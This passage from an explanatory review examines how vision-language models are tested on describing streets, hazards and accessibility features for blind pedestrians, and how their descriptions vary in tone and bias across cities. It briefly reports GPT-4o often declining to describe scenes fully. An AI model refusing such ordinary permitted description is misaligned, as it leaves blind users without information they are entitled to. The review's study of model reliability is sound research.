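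Comparing equally busy scenes from both districts would test whether busyness explains the difference in descriptions. But if the second district is busier, the matched photographs are not typical of it, and people who walk there will get worse descriptions than the matched comparison suggests. A careful study would report both the matched and unmatched results. Researchers can also use computer-generated pictures to vary one detail while keeping almost everything else constant, though a model may handle these differently from a blurred photograph taken on a phone.

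### Tone and word choice

Unsupported judgements are harder to count than missing ramps because there is no fixed list of them. One approach is to score the tone of every description automatically. VADER, a common tool for this, looks up words in a list of positive and negative ratings and combines the ratings. Another is to find words that appear more often in descriptions of one district than of another. Either approach can process thousands of descriptions and might reveal, for instance, that "charming" is common in one district and "run-down" in another.

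Neither method checks the words against the photograph. "Broken paving blocks the ramp" has a negative tone but may be the most useful sentence in a description, so a model that warns about hazards could look biased against districts with poorly kept sidewalks. Refusals also affect the scores. In Panda and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o had one of the largest shifts in tone but very few unsupported inferences, and it often declined to describe the scene fully.

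Comparing long lists of words can also produce false differences. A researcher who compares 1,000 words between two districts, using the usual 5 percent threshold, should expect about 50 to appear different by chance. The researcher can use a stricter threshold, or take the words that stood out and test them on a second set of photographs.

### Model judges

Researchers increasingly use a second AI model to grade the descriptions. Unlike simple word matching, this model can recognise that "bumpy yellow tiles" and "tactile paving" may mean the same thing. It can also check for unsupported inferences, not just omissions.

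The omissions and biases a judge can detect depend on the material it receives. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a test of audio-visual captions, instructs its judge to go through the facts in a reference description and score the proportion that the caption covers, with the lowest score, 1, for less than a fifth. This method can detect the omission of a fact only if the reference contains that fact. A judge that receives two descriptions without the picture, as in Panda and colleagues' audit, can detect that only one of them calls a person "tense", but not whether the person looks tense.

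*CapProbe* (2026) has a judge model try to answer a large set of questions about each picture from its caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions had the best result in August 2026, when the judge could answer 73.7 percent of the questions from them. All the models did worst on counts, attributes and camera features. Gemini's captions were also among the least dense in information, averaging 561 tokens against 222 for GPT-5.5. Longer captions take longer to hear, which matters to someone listening at a junction.

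These figures depend on which model is the judge. When judges are given only the caption, one may infer an answer from a hint where another gives none. A judge that is given the photograph can share the tested model's weaknesses, and if neither model detects the scooter on the ramp, the description passes despite omitting it.

### Human annotators

All these methods depend on people to label the photographs, write the references or check a sample of the judge's decisions. Sighted annotators can confirm whether a description is true only if they look at the picture. Partly for this reason, *ContextRef* (2023), which tests automatic scores against human ratings, relies mainly on ratings that sighted people gave after seeing the image. But someone who has just seen a scooter lying across the ramp may not notice that the description omits it. A written checklist of features would help annotators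 catch such omissions.

Annotators also disagree, especially about what is relevant. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, had pairs of sighted annotators judge whether machine-written requests for navigation help were natural and practical. The two agreed 62 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if each had approved half the requests at random. Kim and colleagues kept only the requests on which both annotators agreed, a common practice that removes the hardest cases from the test. Averaging ratings of whether a street looks "unsafe" has a similar drawback, because a middling average can hide a sharp division between residents and outsiders.

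Annotators can disagree even about whether a photograph shows tactile paving, and how a study handles those photographs can change its results. Suppose the paving in five of the second district's 40 photographs is too worn for annotators to agree that it is there, and the model neither mentions nor confirms it in any of them. Dropping those five raises the district's mention rate from 20 to 23 percent and its recognition rate from 75 to 86 percent, so the model now appears to recognise paving better in the second district than in the first.

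## Tests of whether models report sidewalks, crossings and hazards

Researchers can avoid some of these disagreements by measuring the street itself. For *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) photographed sidewalks at four places in Seoul in July 2026 and measured the width and slope of each stretch with a laser meter. They gave the 514 photographs to four VLMs and asked about one attribute at a time: the clear width, the slope along the sidewalk, the slope across it, or the condition of the pavement on a scale from A (like new) to E (impassable).

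Each prompt named the attribute, so the tests did not measure whether the models would mention it unprompted. Most tests of this kind work the same way and measure recognition. A model can pass them and still leave a feature out of its descriptions. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't identify stairs when asked about them is unlikely to include them in a general description.

### Widths, slopes and pavement

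Lieu and colleagues asked each model each question 30 times per photograph and took the range containing the middle 90 percent of its answers. If the spread of a model's answers reliably indicated how large its errors were, about 90 percent of the measured values would fall inside these ranges. The first three rows of the table show the percentage that did. The last row shows how often the model's most common pavement grade matched the grade a researcher had assigned on site.

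| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width inside range | 42% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Slope along sidewalk inside range | 33% | 36% | 35% | 47% |
| Slope across sidewalk inside range | 40% | 17% | 38% | 40% |
| Pavement grade correct | 21% | 62% | 11% | 10% |

All four models overestimated sidewalk width. The median error ranged from 0.40 metres for GPT-5.2 to 1.05 metres for InternVL3.5-8B, which is large relative to the Korean standard of 2 metres, or 1.5 where space is tight. Lieu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models estimate the whole paved strip, whereas the official width excludes space taken up by poles, benches and other fixed objects. If they are right, a model could report a comfortable width for a sidewalk where street furniture leaves only a narrow gap, and the user would have no hint that the furniture was there.

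The models may be better at grading pavement than these results suggest. GPT-5.2 gave a B to 383 of the 412 sidewalks that the researcher had graded A, but a different grader might have agreed with it more often. Still, answering A every time would have been correct for 80 percent of the photographs, a much higher share than Gemini 3 Flash got right. Only six photographs showed pavement at grade D, and none at E, so the study can't establish whether any of the models would notice a dangerous surface.

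The researchers also worked out how much wider the ranges needed to be. They split the photographs at random into two halves of 257, and for each photograph in one half they calculated how far the true value lay outside the model's range:

miss = max(bottom of range − true value, true value − top of range)

The result is negative when the true value lies inside the range. They sorted the 257 misses from smallest to largest, took the 233rd (90 percent of 258, rounded up), and extended both ends of every range in the other half by that amount. This method, called conformal prediction, ensures that on average at least 90 percent of the new ranges contain the true value, as long as the two sets of photographs are of the same kind. This holds even for a poor model, but its ranges will be very wide.

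Errors in the width estimates ran mostly in one direction, and correcting the two ends of each range separately gave narrower ranges, but these were still too wide for most purposes. On one photograph, GPT-5.2 most often answered 2.0 metres, and the corrected range was 0.75 to 2.77 metres, which extends far below the 1.5-metre minimum and far above the 2-metre standard. The ranges for the slope across the sidewalk extended at least 4 degrees either way, while the general limit is 1.15 degrees. A better model may not help much with slope, because a photograph taken along the middle of a sidewalk hardly shows its sideways tilt.

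Lieu and colleagues planned to include curb ramps and tactile paving, but dropped both because nearly all the examples they found met the standards, so a model that called every ramp compliant would have scored almost perfectly. The study therefore has good measurements of features that matter mainly to wheelchair users, but none of the features that matter most to blind pedestrians.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

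A blind user who doubts an answer may ask the question again, but getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is correct. Lieu and colleagues examined the quarter of photographs for which each model's answers about width agreed most closely. For 77 to 90 percent of these photographs, depending on the model, the measured width lay outside the range of the model's answers. For the slope across the sidewalk, GPT-5.2's figure was 96 percent.

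In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the width in each of ten photographs 30 times, and its answer for a given photograph never changed. Its estimates were about as accurate as the other models'. The team attributes the lack of variation to how the service generated its answers, and left the model out of the main study because their method needs answers that vary.

Older models had the same problem with much simpler pictures. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, photographed arrangements of chairs and asked each model about each picture 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted two chairs in one picture of three and four in a picture of five, every time. It was right every time about one other arrangement of three chairs.

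Taking a second photograph from another spot is probably a better check than repeating the question, since small changes in a scene often changed the answer. But if the two answers disagree, the user still doesn't know which to believe.

### Counting and direction

In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o counted the chairs correctly 94 percent of the time, and the other five models did so between 44 and 76 percent of the time. The researchers then photographed two chairs at different distances, flipped some of the pictures left to right, and asked the models which chair was closer. Flipping a picture doesn't change which chair is nearer, but GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 13 to 81 percent on one picture when the flip moved the nearer chair to the left. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 77 to 12 percent on another when the flip moved the nearer chair to the right. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose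 the chair on the right, while GPT-4o scored at least 99 percent on every picture.

Some correct answers were of little use to a blind person. When the chairs in the question differed in colour, the models, including GPT-4o, often identified the nearer one by its colour instead of its position. This resembles An and colleagues' example of a description that mentions a parked car but leaves out its direction.

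Chairs in a room are very different from traffic at a junction, and newer models have replaced all the models in these tests. *mmWalk* (2025) uses simulated streets. Its creators walked a virtual pedestrian through a driving simulator, collected views from the walker, a guide dog and a drone, and had GPT-4o write about 69,000 questions and reference answers. GPT-4o-mini marked the models' replies out of 100. Of six small open models, InternVL2-8B did best overall before any extra training. It scored 31 on counting, 17 on spatial questions and 15 on judging risks.

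Training InternVL2-8B on *mmWalk*'s examples raised its score on risk questions to 54, but its scores on counting and spatial questions reached only 36 and 28. Part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o phrases an answer about risk, since GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the reference answers for the test. On a separate set of questions about real outdoor video, the retrained model was 21.6 percent accurate, compared with 18.5 percent for the original. Training on simulated streets helps, but on this evidence it doesn't teach a model of this size to tell a user reliably where things are.

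### Hazards the models could not find

*Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) tested four older models with yes-or-no questions about hazards in more than 800 street photographs from 20 cities. The models were told that the answers were for people with low vision. Qwen-VL did best, finding 70 percent of the hazards that human annotators had marked, but its results varied widely by type of hazard.

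| Hazard | All answers correct | Hazards found | "Yes" answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 82% | 70% | 83% |
| Crowding | 76% | 77% | 62% |
| Crossings | 84% | 57% | 57% |
| Obstacles in the path | 66% | 57% | 71% |
| Damaged, wet or sloping surface | 90% | 24% | 33% |
| Path that is not a sidewalk | 42% | 24% | 14% |
| Stairs | 95% | 20% | 17% |
| Construction | 92% | 17% | 13% |

The row for stairs shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. Most of the photographs have no stairs, so a model that nearly always answers no will be right 95 percent of the time while missing four out of five flights. If Qwen-VL mentions only the stairs it can confirm, then by the mention-rate formula its descriptions can include at most a fifth of all flights, whatever the prompt.

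By contrast, ViLT, an early model that picks its answers from a fixed list, answered yes to almost everything. It found 87 percent of the hazards, but it also reported a hazard in 96 percent of the cases where there was none. Someone relying on it would soon ignore its warnings. False reports can also be dangerous, as when SceneScout reported crossing signals that did not exist.

The results are published by continent, not by city. Qwen-VL found 63 percent of the hazards in African photographs, 68 percent in European ones, 77 percent in American and Asian ones, and 84 percent in those from Oceania. Valls and Sanchez-Riera conclude that the model generalises well, because a combined score that also counts false alarms varied only from 0.66 to 0.73. This is partly fair, since the model also raised more false alarms in Oceania than anywhere else. But a missed hazard and a false alarm affect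 a pedestrian differently, and a combined score doesn't show the balance between them. The hazards probably also differed between places, so the lower figure for Africa could reflect more broken pavement and fewer cars in the sample rather than any difficulty with African streets.

Valls and Sanchez-Riera also turn the answers into a map of risk, and their arithmetic can hide a hazard even when the model finds it. Eight main questions carry weights: 1 for construction, bad surfaces and paths that aren't sidewalks, 0.6 for crossings, stairs and obstacles, and 0.3 for crowds and vehicles. A yes adds the full weight and a no subtracts an eighth of it. The total, divided by the sum of the weights (5.4), is the score. For a photograph in which construction is the only hazard, and the model answers all eight questions correctly, the score is

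(1 − 4.4 ÷ 8) ÷ 5.4 = 0.08

The map labels anything up to 0.15 as safe. A route planner using it could therefore send a blind person into roadworks that the model had recognised.

The system asks whether a crossing has a signal only after the model has said that there is a crossing. Qwen-VL missed 43 percent of the crossings, so it would never be asked about signals at those places. The scores for follow-up questions cover only features that were really there, so they don't include the false details a model might add after wrongly reporting a feature.

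### Warnings without a question

A person walking with a live assistant cannot ask about every hazard, so the assistant has to speak without being asked. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model will do this at the right moment. It uses 530 videos, about 44 hours of footage, that blind and low-vision people filmed, mostly during their daily lives, and posted online. Sighted annotators marked the moments when a warning or guidance would have been useful and wrote what an assistant should say.

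The benchmark has three tasks. For reminders, the model follows the video and has to warn the user in time. For questions, it answers a question the user might ask, such as what colour a traffic light is. For guided interaction, it gives step-by-step instructions, for example to help the user bring an object into view. Hardly any public videos show guided interaction, so the annotators filmed 231, imitating what they had seen in the BLV people's recordings. GPT-5 scored all the answers by comparing them with the written ones, which could favour its own answers, since it was also one of the models tested.

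| Model | Reminders | Questions | Guided interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8 | 38.9 | 27.1 |
| LiveCC | 3.1 | 37.1 | 22.0 |

Every model scored far lower on reminders than on questions. GPT-5's score on questions was almost three times its score on reminders. This gap doesn't measure only the difference between recognising something and mentioning it unasked, because the tasks differ in other ways. A reminder has to come within a window of a few seconds, and the two tasks don't cover the same events. The three commercial models were also given one frame at a time during the reminder task, without the earlier video, so their scores may understate how well they could do with it.

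The reminders are also not truly unasked, because the prompt for each of the 21 types of event tells the model what to watch for. The obstacle prompt, for example, asks for anything close to the user's path and lists people, vehicles, poles, curbs and walls. On a real street, all 21 types could occur in any order, and a model with a single general instruction would have to choose among them. It would probably do worse than these scores suggest, but nobody will know by how much until someone tests the same videos with one general prompt.

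Even with the event named, GPT-5 scored 19 on obstacles, 6 on keeping the user within a crosswalk and 9 on pedestrian lights. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on the lights, at 29, and on finding tactile paths, at 41 to GPT-5's 26, but only 4 on crosswalks. Both models did relatively well on road surfaces, where GPT-5 scored 43 and Gemini 53. These results are not fully consistent with Qwen-VL's failures in the 20-city test. The two tests used different models, pictures and scoring, so a user should be wary of any general rule about which hazards VLMs can detect.

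A missed event scores zero, and a warning given in time earns marks for its content, so the score for reminders is roughly

share of events flagged in time × average mark for the warning

Liu and colleagues report how often models flagged events in time for the open models only. InternVL3.5-8B did so for 43 percent of events. When the researchers gave it the right stretch of video and asked for the warning, it averaged 44 out of 100. Multiplying the two figures gives 19, close to its actual score of 18.5. Better timing alone would therefore raise its score to about 44 at most, and better wording would not help with the events it failed to flag in time.

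The share of events flagged in time is easy to inflate, because false alarms don't count against a model. LiveCC, which comments on video as it plays, commented during 76 percent of the events, more than any other model. But it commented nearly all the time, mostly on things unrelated to the hazard, so it scored only 3. A blind pedestrian would be better off without it, because constant commentary makes it harder to listen for traffic.

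The models can also be too slow to warn users in time. With 32 frames of video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 4.6 seconds to respond on a data-centre graphics card, and InternVL3.5 took about 15.5. Someone walking at one metre per second covers 4.6 metres in the shorter of those times, but the annotators' guidelines place most obstacle warnings 1.5 to 2 metres before the object, so the user would hit it before the warning came. Newer hardware and smaller inputs can cut the delay, and Liu and colleagues found that using fewer frames barely affected accuracy.

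A user's question can mislead a model. In one example, a person standing on a fixed staircase asked why the escalator wasn't moving. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both answered that the escalator might be out of service. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the person was on the stairs and that there were escalators on either side. The larger models seem better at correcting a false premise, which matters especially for blind users because their questions often rest on a guess about what is in front of them.

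Li and colleagues also partly tested whether models give warnings without being asked. Five models had to guide a user to an empty seat in 13 scenes, and two graduate students judged whether the instructions also warned of obstacles on the way. GPT-4o warned of them correctly 84 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64 percent. These figures are much higher than any in *VIABench*, but the scenes were photographs of classrooms and offices with a backpack or a box placed in the way. The researchers had also written a system prompt for the task, so the warnings may not have been entirely unprompted.

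None of these tests asks models to describe a street freely and then checks the descriptions for a list of features. *mmWalk* includes a category of questions that ask for descriptions, on which InternVL2-8B scored 47 before extra training. But the score depends on agreement with GPT-4o's answer, so a model loses no marks for omitting something that GPT-4o also omitted.

Lieu and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and, in the pilot, Claude Opus 4.6), but asked them only about widths, slopes and pavement. The low scores for hazards and warnings come from older models. Newer models may well have improved, perhaps by a lot, but higher scores on the same yes-or-no questions would not show what they mention without being asked.

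### Expert guidance

If a model overlooks features because its instructions are too general, adding expert guidance might help. Wang, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs See What Sensors Feel?*, tried this for wheelchair access on the University of Florida campus. Their system first has the model list features in Google Street View pictures, such as curb ramps, cracks or parked vehicles. It then looks up relevant passages in a small collection of American accessibility standards, campus design rules and advice from wheelchair users and other experts. With those passages in the prompt, the model answers ten questions about the place and gives it a score from 10 (very poor) to 50 (excellent).

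To check the scores, one researcher pushed another person, who was not disabled, around campus in a manual wheelchair with a phone attached to record its position. The team compared the model's score for each of 407 locations with how long the wheelchair stayed there, assuming that people slow down or stop where travel is difficult. Higher scores should therefore go with shorter stays, so the desired result was a negative correlation, with −1 as a perfect match. A positive correlation would mean that the model tended to give higher scores to places where the wheelchair stayed longer.

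For InternVL3-78B, the strongest model, guidance strengthened the correlation between the scores and lingering time from −0.40 to −0.54. The share of the variation in lingering time that the scores account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 16 to 29 percent. The correlation went from −0.38 to −0.46 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.40 to −0.47 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Two much smaller models stayed close to zero even with guidance, at −0.13 and −0.10.

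Asking ten questions instead of one made a bigger difference. With a single overall question, InternVL3-78B's correlation was only −0.21. This is indirect evidence that naming features matters, because a model that has to assess the curb, the surface and the obstacles separately is less likely to skip one. An app could do the same by running through a checklist before it writes a description, but that wouldn't help with a feature the model can't detect. Under Wang and colleagues' design, if the model leaves a feature off its first list, the system may not retrieve the guidance that covers it.

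The system still had trouble with slightly damaged surfaces, temporary obstructions and barriers visible from only some angles. Some of this trouble comes from the images. A Street View picture taken from the road may reduce a cracked slab to a few pixels, and a picture from another day won't show this week's construction fence. Expert guidance can't supply what the picture lacks, and it could make the rating less accurate if the picture shows a barrier that has since been removed and the expert rules require a large deduction for it.

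Lingering time is also a rough measure of difficulty, because a wheelchair may stop for a red light, a crowd or a wrong turn, and the team did not inspect the places where it stopped. The route left out places a wheelchair couldn't go, so the worst barriers are missing from the data. In the comparison, the team changed document retrieval and expert advice at the same time, so the results can't show which one helped.

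The scores are more convincing as a way to decide where to send an inspector. The 20 locations that InternVL3-78B rated most troublesome were all in the slowest tenth of the campus, where chance would have put about two of them. But a person planning a route would also need to know about the other 21 of the 41 slowest places. The score would be of limited use to a blind person anyway, because a place can score highly for a smooth ramp, which doesn't indicate how to find the edge of the road.

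### Curb-ramp detectors

Developers can train a separate detector for a single feature. In *RampNet*, O'Meara, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this for curb ramps, using official lists of ramp locations in New York, Portland and Bend, Oregon. They matched each location to nearby Street View panoramas, left out any ramp installed after the panorama was taken, and used a first model to mark where the ramps appeared. This produced about 214,000 panoramas with 850,000 labelled ramps. They then trained the detector on these panoramas, about a fifth of which they had chosen for being well away from any known ramp.

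The detector gives each ramp it reports a confidence score. Lowering the cut-off finds more ramps but also produces more false detections, so O'Meara and colleagues report average precision, which summarises the share of correct detections across all cut-offs. A perfect detector would score 1, and theirs scored 0.92 on 1,000 panoramas they labelled by hand. An earlier detector, trained on volunteers' labels, found 79 percent of ramps, but only 34 percent of its detections were real. The difference came largely from the training data, which supports the idea that a model can learn to recognise an accessibility feature once it has enough labelled examples.

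The detector's 0.92 can't be compared directly with the low figures for VLMs, because nobody ran both on the same pictures in these tests, and finding a ramp is a different task from noticing roadworks or judging a slope. It is more useful to compare how they work. A detector checks every picture for ramps, even when the user hasn't asked about them and there are many shops to describe. An app could pass the detector's findings to a VLM with an instruction to include them, which would deal with the problem of selection for ramps.

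The detector also marks where in the picture it found the ramp. A sighted tester can look at that point and see whether a ramp is there, which is much quicker than checking a description that mentions a ramp at the corner without marking its position. In principle, an app could use the same point to tell the user which way to turn. Requiring a VLM to mark the location of each feature it mentions would bring some of the same benefits, but it would not help with omissions, because the model would not mark a feature it never mentions.

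O'Meara and colleagues examined 100 mistakes in their automatic labels and found that 27 involved ramps blocked from view and 8 involved driveways. The detector was trained on those labels, so it may make some of the same mistakes. It does not assess whether a ramp is too steep or has tactile paving, and a blind user would need a second detector for the paving. The test panoramas came from the same three cities as the training ones, all with unusually good records of their ramps, and accuracy could be lower in a city whose corners look different.

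## Comparisons of descriptions across cities and neighbourhoods

In an unfamiliar city, a curb-ramp detector can miss ramps or report ones that aren't there. A VLM can make the same mistakes, and the tone of its descriptions can also vary from city to city. Researchers have looked for such differences mostly by asking models how safe, wealthy or beautiful a street looks and comparing the answers with people's ratings.

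Scores for safety or wealth are only indirect evidence about the descriptions that blind and low-vision people receive. None of these researchers wrote their prompts for them, and a model asked to rate a street's safety has to make a judgement that a description could leave out. A skewed score shows that the model has an association that could affect its descriptions, but not how often that association appears when the model describes a crossing.

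### 72,000 descriptions of 3,000 streets

In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to comparing descriptions across cities, because they asked for free descriptions as well as scores. They chose 3,000 Google and Baidu street-view images, balanced across 20 world regions and different types of street. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each image in 55 to 75 words, and told the models to use only visible evidence and not to identify the location.

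Three models each described 3,000 images once for each of eight prompts, producing 72,000 descriptions. One prompt was neutral, and the other seven were persona prompts that told the model to look at the street as a person with a cultural background from a particular region, such as sub-Saharan Africa.

To measure how much a persona changed a description, the team used a sentence encoder, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared the lists by their cosine, as CLIPScore does for a picture and its caption:

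distance = 1 − cos(neutral description, persona description)

The average distance from the neutral description was 0.134 for the European and North American persona and 0.174 for the other six, a difference of about 23 percent. The European and North American persona was the closest for all three models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the "neutral" prompt already reflects a cultural position, although they don't treat the European and North American view as the correct one.

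The distances don't show which words changed. A model might have listed the same objects each time and added a remark about how familiar the street felt. The results also don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western views. The persona for Oceania, which includes Australia and New Zealand as well as the Pacific islands, was one of the two farthest from neutral, at 0.180. When the team repeated the test with 20 narrower regions, North America and Western Europe were closest to neutral.

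The gap is small compared with the difference between descriptions written by models and by people, which was more than 0.5 on a set of British photographs.

The same three models also scored every image from 0 to 100 on six qualities. The European and North American persona again changed the scores least, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the model, and the sub-Saharan African persona changed them most, by 0.35 to 0.51. Wealth and safety scores changed more than beauty scores. Those two scores are unsupported judgements, because a photograph can show a cracked wall but not what the residents earn or how often someone is robbed.

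### Tone by region

To measure tone, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is positive and the probability that it is negative:

sentiment = probability positive − probability negative

The result runs from −1 to 1 and measures the classifier's confidence that a text is positive, not how warm the text is. If every description were clearly positive or clearly negative, an average of 0.9 would mean that 95 percent were positive.

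With the neutral prompt, nine of the ten regions with the lowest average sentiment were in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Caribbean streets averaged 0.772 and West African streets 0.798. But five other Global South regions were among the ten highest, including the Pacific islands at 0.949 and Middle Africa at 0.915. If every description were either clearly positive or clearly negative, these averages would mean that about 89 percent were positive for the Caribbean and 97 percent for the Pacific islands.

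Some of the difference came from the kinds of street in each sample. Adjusting for visual type raised the West African average from 0.798 to 0.848. The rest could be bias or real differences in upkeep that the visual types were too coarse to capture, and tone scores can't distinguish between the two. The three models differed most on streets in the Caribbean, Northern Africa, Central Asia and Western Africa, so the tone a user hears about a street there may depend heavily on which app they use.

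To compare AI descriptions with human ones, the team used 1,000 photographs from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a volunteer archive that aims to document every square kilometre of the two islands. A contributor had written a description of each photograph.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.387 | 0.823 to 0.975 |
| Average distance from the group's centre | 0.734 | 0.391 to 0.418 |
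| Share of word pairs that are different | 0.686 | 0.337 to 0.392 |

The second row measures variety of meaning. The team averaged the lists of numbers for all the descriptions in a group to find the group's centre, then averaged the descriptions' distances from it. A group of identical texts would score 0. The third row, DISTINCT-2, measures variety of wording by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of two-word sequences. "A wide street and a wide road" contains six, but "a wide" occurs twice, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

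Some of the models' uniformity comes from the study's design. Many volunteers wrote whatever they liked about their photographs, while each model followed one prompt that set a fixed length for its descriptions. That prompt also asked for the "overall character of the place", which probably led to pleasant adjectives. An app's prompt imposes a similar uniformity, though, and if almost every street is made to sound pleasant, a blind reader learns very little from the word "pleasant".

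### Safety ratings in 56 cities

Models also tend to give favourable answers when asked to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, gave four models this choice for 1,530 street images from 56 cities. The human labels came from Place Pulse 2.0, a project in which online volunteers picked the safer-looking of two street images. An algorithm turned these votes into a score for each image, and the researchers labelled every image below the median "unsafe".

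The table shows how often each model called a street unsafe, compared with 51.0 percent in the labels. The other two columns compare each city's share of unsafe streets according to the model with the share according to the labels.

| Model | Streets called unsafe | Correlation across cities | Slope across cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
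| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The first column overstates how badly the models did. Splitting the images at the median makes about half of them "unsafe" whatever they show, and the volunteers chose only which of two streets looked safer, not whether either was unsafe. People asked the models' question might also have called far fewer than half the images "unsafe".

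The slopes are more informative because they show that the models made the cities seem too similar, even while ranking them in roughly the same order as the volunteers did. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between cities in the labelled share of unsafe streets came with a ten-point difference in the model's share. GPT-5.1's slope was 0.53, so two cities 40 points apart in the labels would be only about 21 points apart in the model's answers. Beneduce and colleagues point out that random error in the labels also flattens a slope, and the sample averages only 27 images per city, so the models may have understated the differences less than the slopes suggest.

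The models also had much lower F1 scores in the Global South. F1 combines the share of safe streets that a model identified with the share of its "safe" answers that were correct. GPT-5.1 scored 73.3 in the Global North and 50.6 in the Global South, and the other models had similar gaps.

Beneduce and colleagues caution against reading this as proof that the models understand southern cities less well. Suppose that in every city, a model recognises 95 percent of safe streets but mistakes 80 percent of unsafe ones for safe. In a city where 70 of 100 streets are safe, about 67 of the model's 91 "safe" answers are correct, for an F1 of 83. In a city where only 30 of 100 are safe, about 29 of its 85 "safe" answers are correct, and its F1 falls to 50. The model's error rates are the same in both cities, so the gap comes entirely from how common the "safe" label is.

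The labels may also be unreliable. Most Place Pulse volunteers lived in the Global North, so an "unsafe" label on a street in Gaborone may reflect how the street looks to someone who has never been to Botswana. The images date from 2007 to 2012.

Each model also had to give three keywords for its choice. All four associated safety with words such as "well-maintained", "residential", "trees" and "quiet". These are similar to the phrase "quiet residential area", which blind participants have complained about in a street-view prototype. GPT-5.1's common reasons for calling a street unsafe included "no pedestrians" and "deserted". An empty street can therefore count as quiet and safe or as deserted and unsafe, depending on what else is in the picture. A model may have produced its keywords after the fact to justify its choice, so they are better evidence of its vocabulary than of how it decided.

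### Local and national opinion

Unlike Place Pulse, a comparison in Detroit could show how far a model's ratings of streets differ from those of local residents. The researchers collected ratings of the same 85 street photographs from a nationally representative sample of 800 Americans and a representative sample of about 2,430 Detroit residents. Both groups rated how wealthy and disorderly each area looked and how safe it seemed by day and by night. Each photograph received about 28 ratings per question from each group, and GPT-4o answered every question 30 times.

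GPT-4o's average ratings of disorder correlated at 0.8 or higher with the national sample's, but at only 0.16 with the residents'. For safety, the correlation was at least 0.8 with the national sample's ratings and between 0.58 and 0.60 with the residents'. The gap was smallest for wealth, where the correlations were 0.83 with the national sample's ratings and 0.73 with the residents'.

Noise could explain part of the result on disorder. If residents disagree strongly about what counts as disorder, an average of 28 ratings will be unreliable, and no model could match it well. Noise is less likely to explain why the model did worse with residents on every question.

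Race doesn't explain the difference either. Detroit's population is about three-quarters Black, but Black residents' ratings were closer to those of other Detroiters than to those of Black people elsewhere in the country. Living in the city seems to change how people see its streets. GPT-4o was the best of the five models compared, ahead of the newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A smaller test in Montreal covered physical features as well as impressions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, Mushkani (2025) had 12 people from seven community groups label 100 street scenes, half of them computer-generated, under 30 headings. Seven VLMs then did the same. For headings that allowed several labels, the score was the number of labels that both the people and the model chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the people chose "trees" and "shrubs" and the model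 chose "trees" and "grass", the score would be one-third. The best model, Claude Sonnet, averaged 0.48 on these headings and 0.31 across all 30.

Accessibility features were among the categories the models handled worst, even though the prompt named the category and the models only had to choose labels. The models had trouble recognising these features, which a better prompt is unlikely to fix. However, the human labels are weak evidence because each scene had only one to three annotators.

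The models did better on headings where people agreed with one another, and worse on overall impressions. The Montreal participants most often called a scene "accessible" or "comfortable", while several models chose "not applicable" much more often than people did. Mushkani notes that this may be reasonable when the visual evidence is weak. For a blind reader, a model that doesn't call a street accessible may be more useful than one that agrees with the majority, because the word doesn't specify who can use the street.

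### Asking the model to answer as a local

A persona prompt that tells a model to answer as a resident may not stop it from reflecting outsiders' views. In Detroit, telling GPT-4o that "you live in Detroit" left its correlation with residents almost unchanged, at 0.15 for disorder and 0.59 to 0.60 for safety.

The instruction didn't make GPT-4o better at identifying which streets residents worry about, but it did lower the model's ratings of Detroit's safety and wealth. This brought its ratings of night-time safety closer to the residents' but moved its ratings of daytime safety and wealth further away. The share of photographs that it rated as significantly safer at night than residents did fell from 52 to 16 percent. But the share that it rated as significantly less safe by day rose from 11 to 38 percent, and the share that it rated as significantly less wealthy rose from 38 to 55 percent.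 Its ratings of disorder differed significantly from the residents' for 64 percent of the photographs, down from 67 percent.

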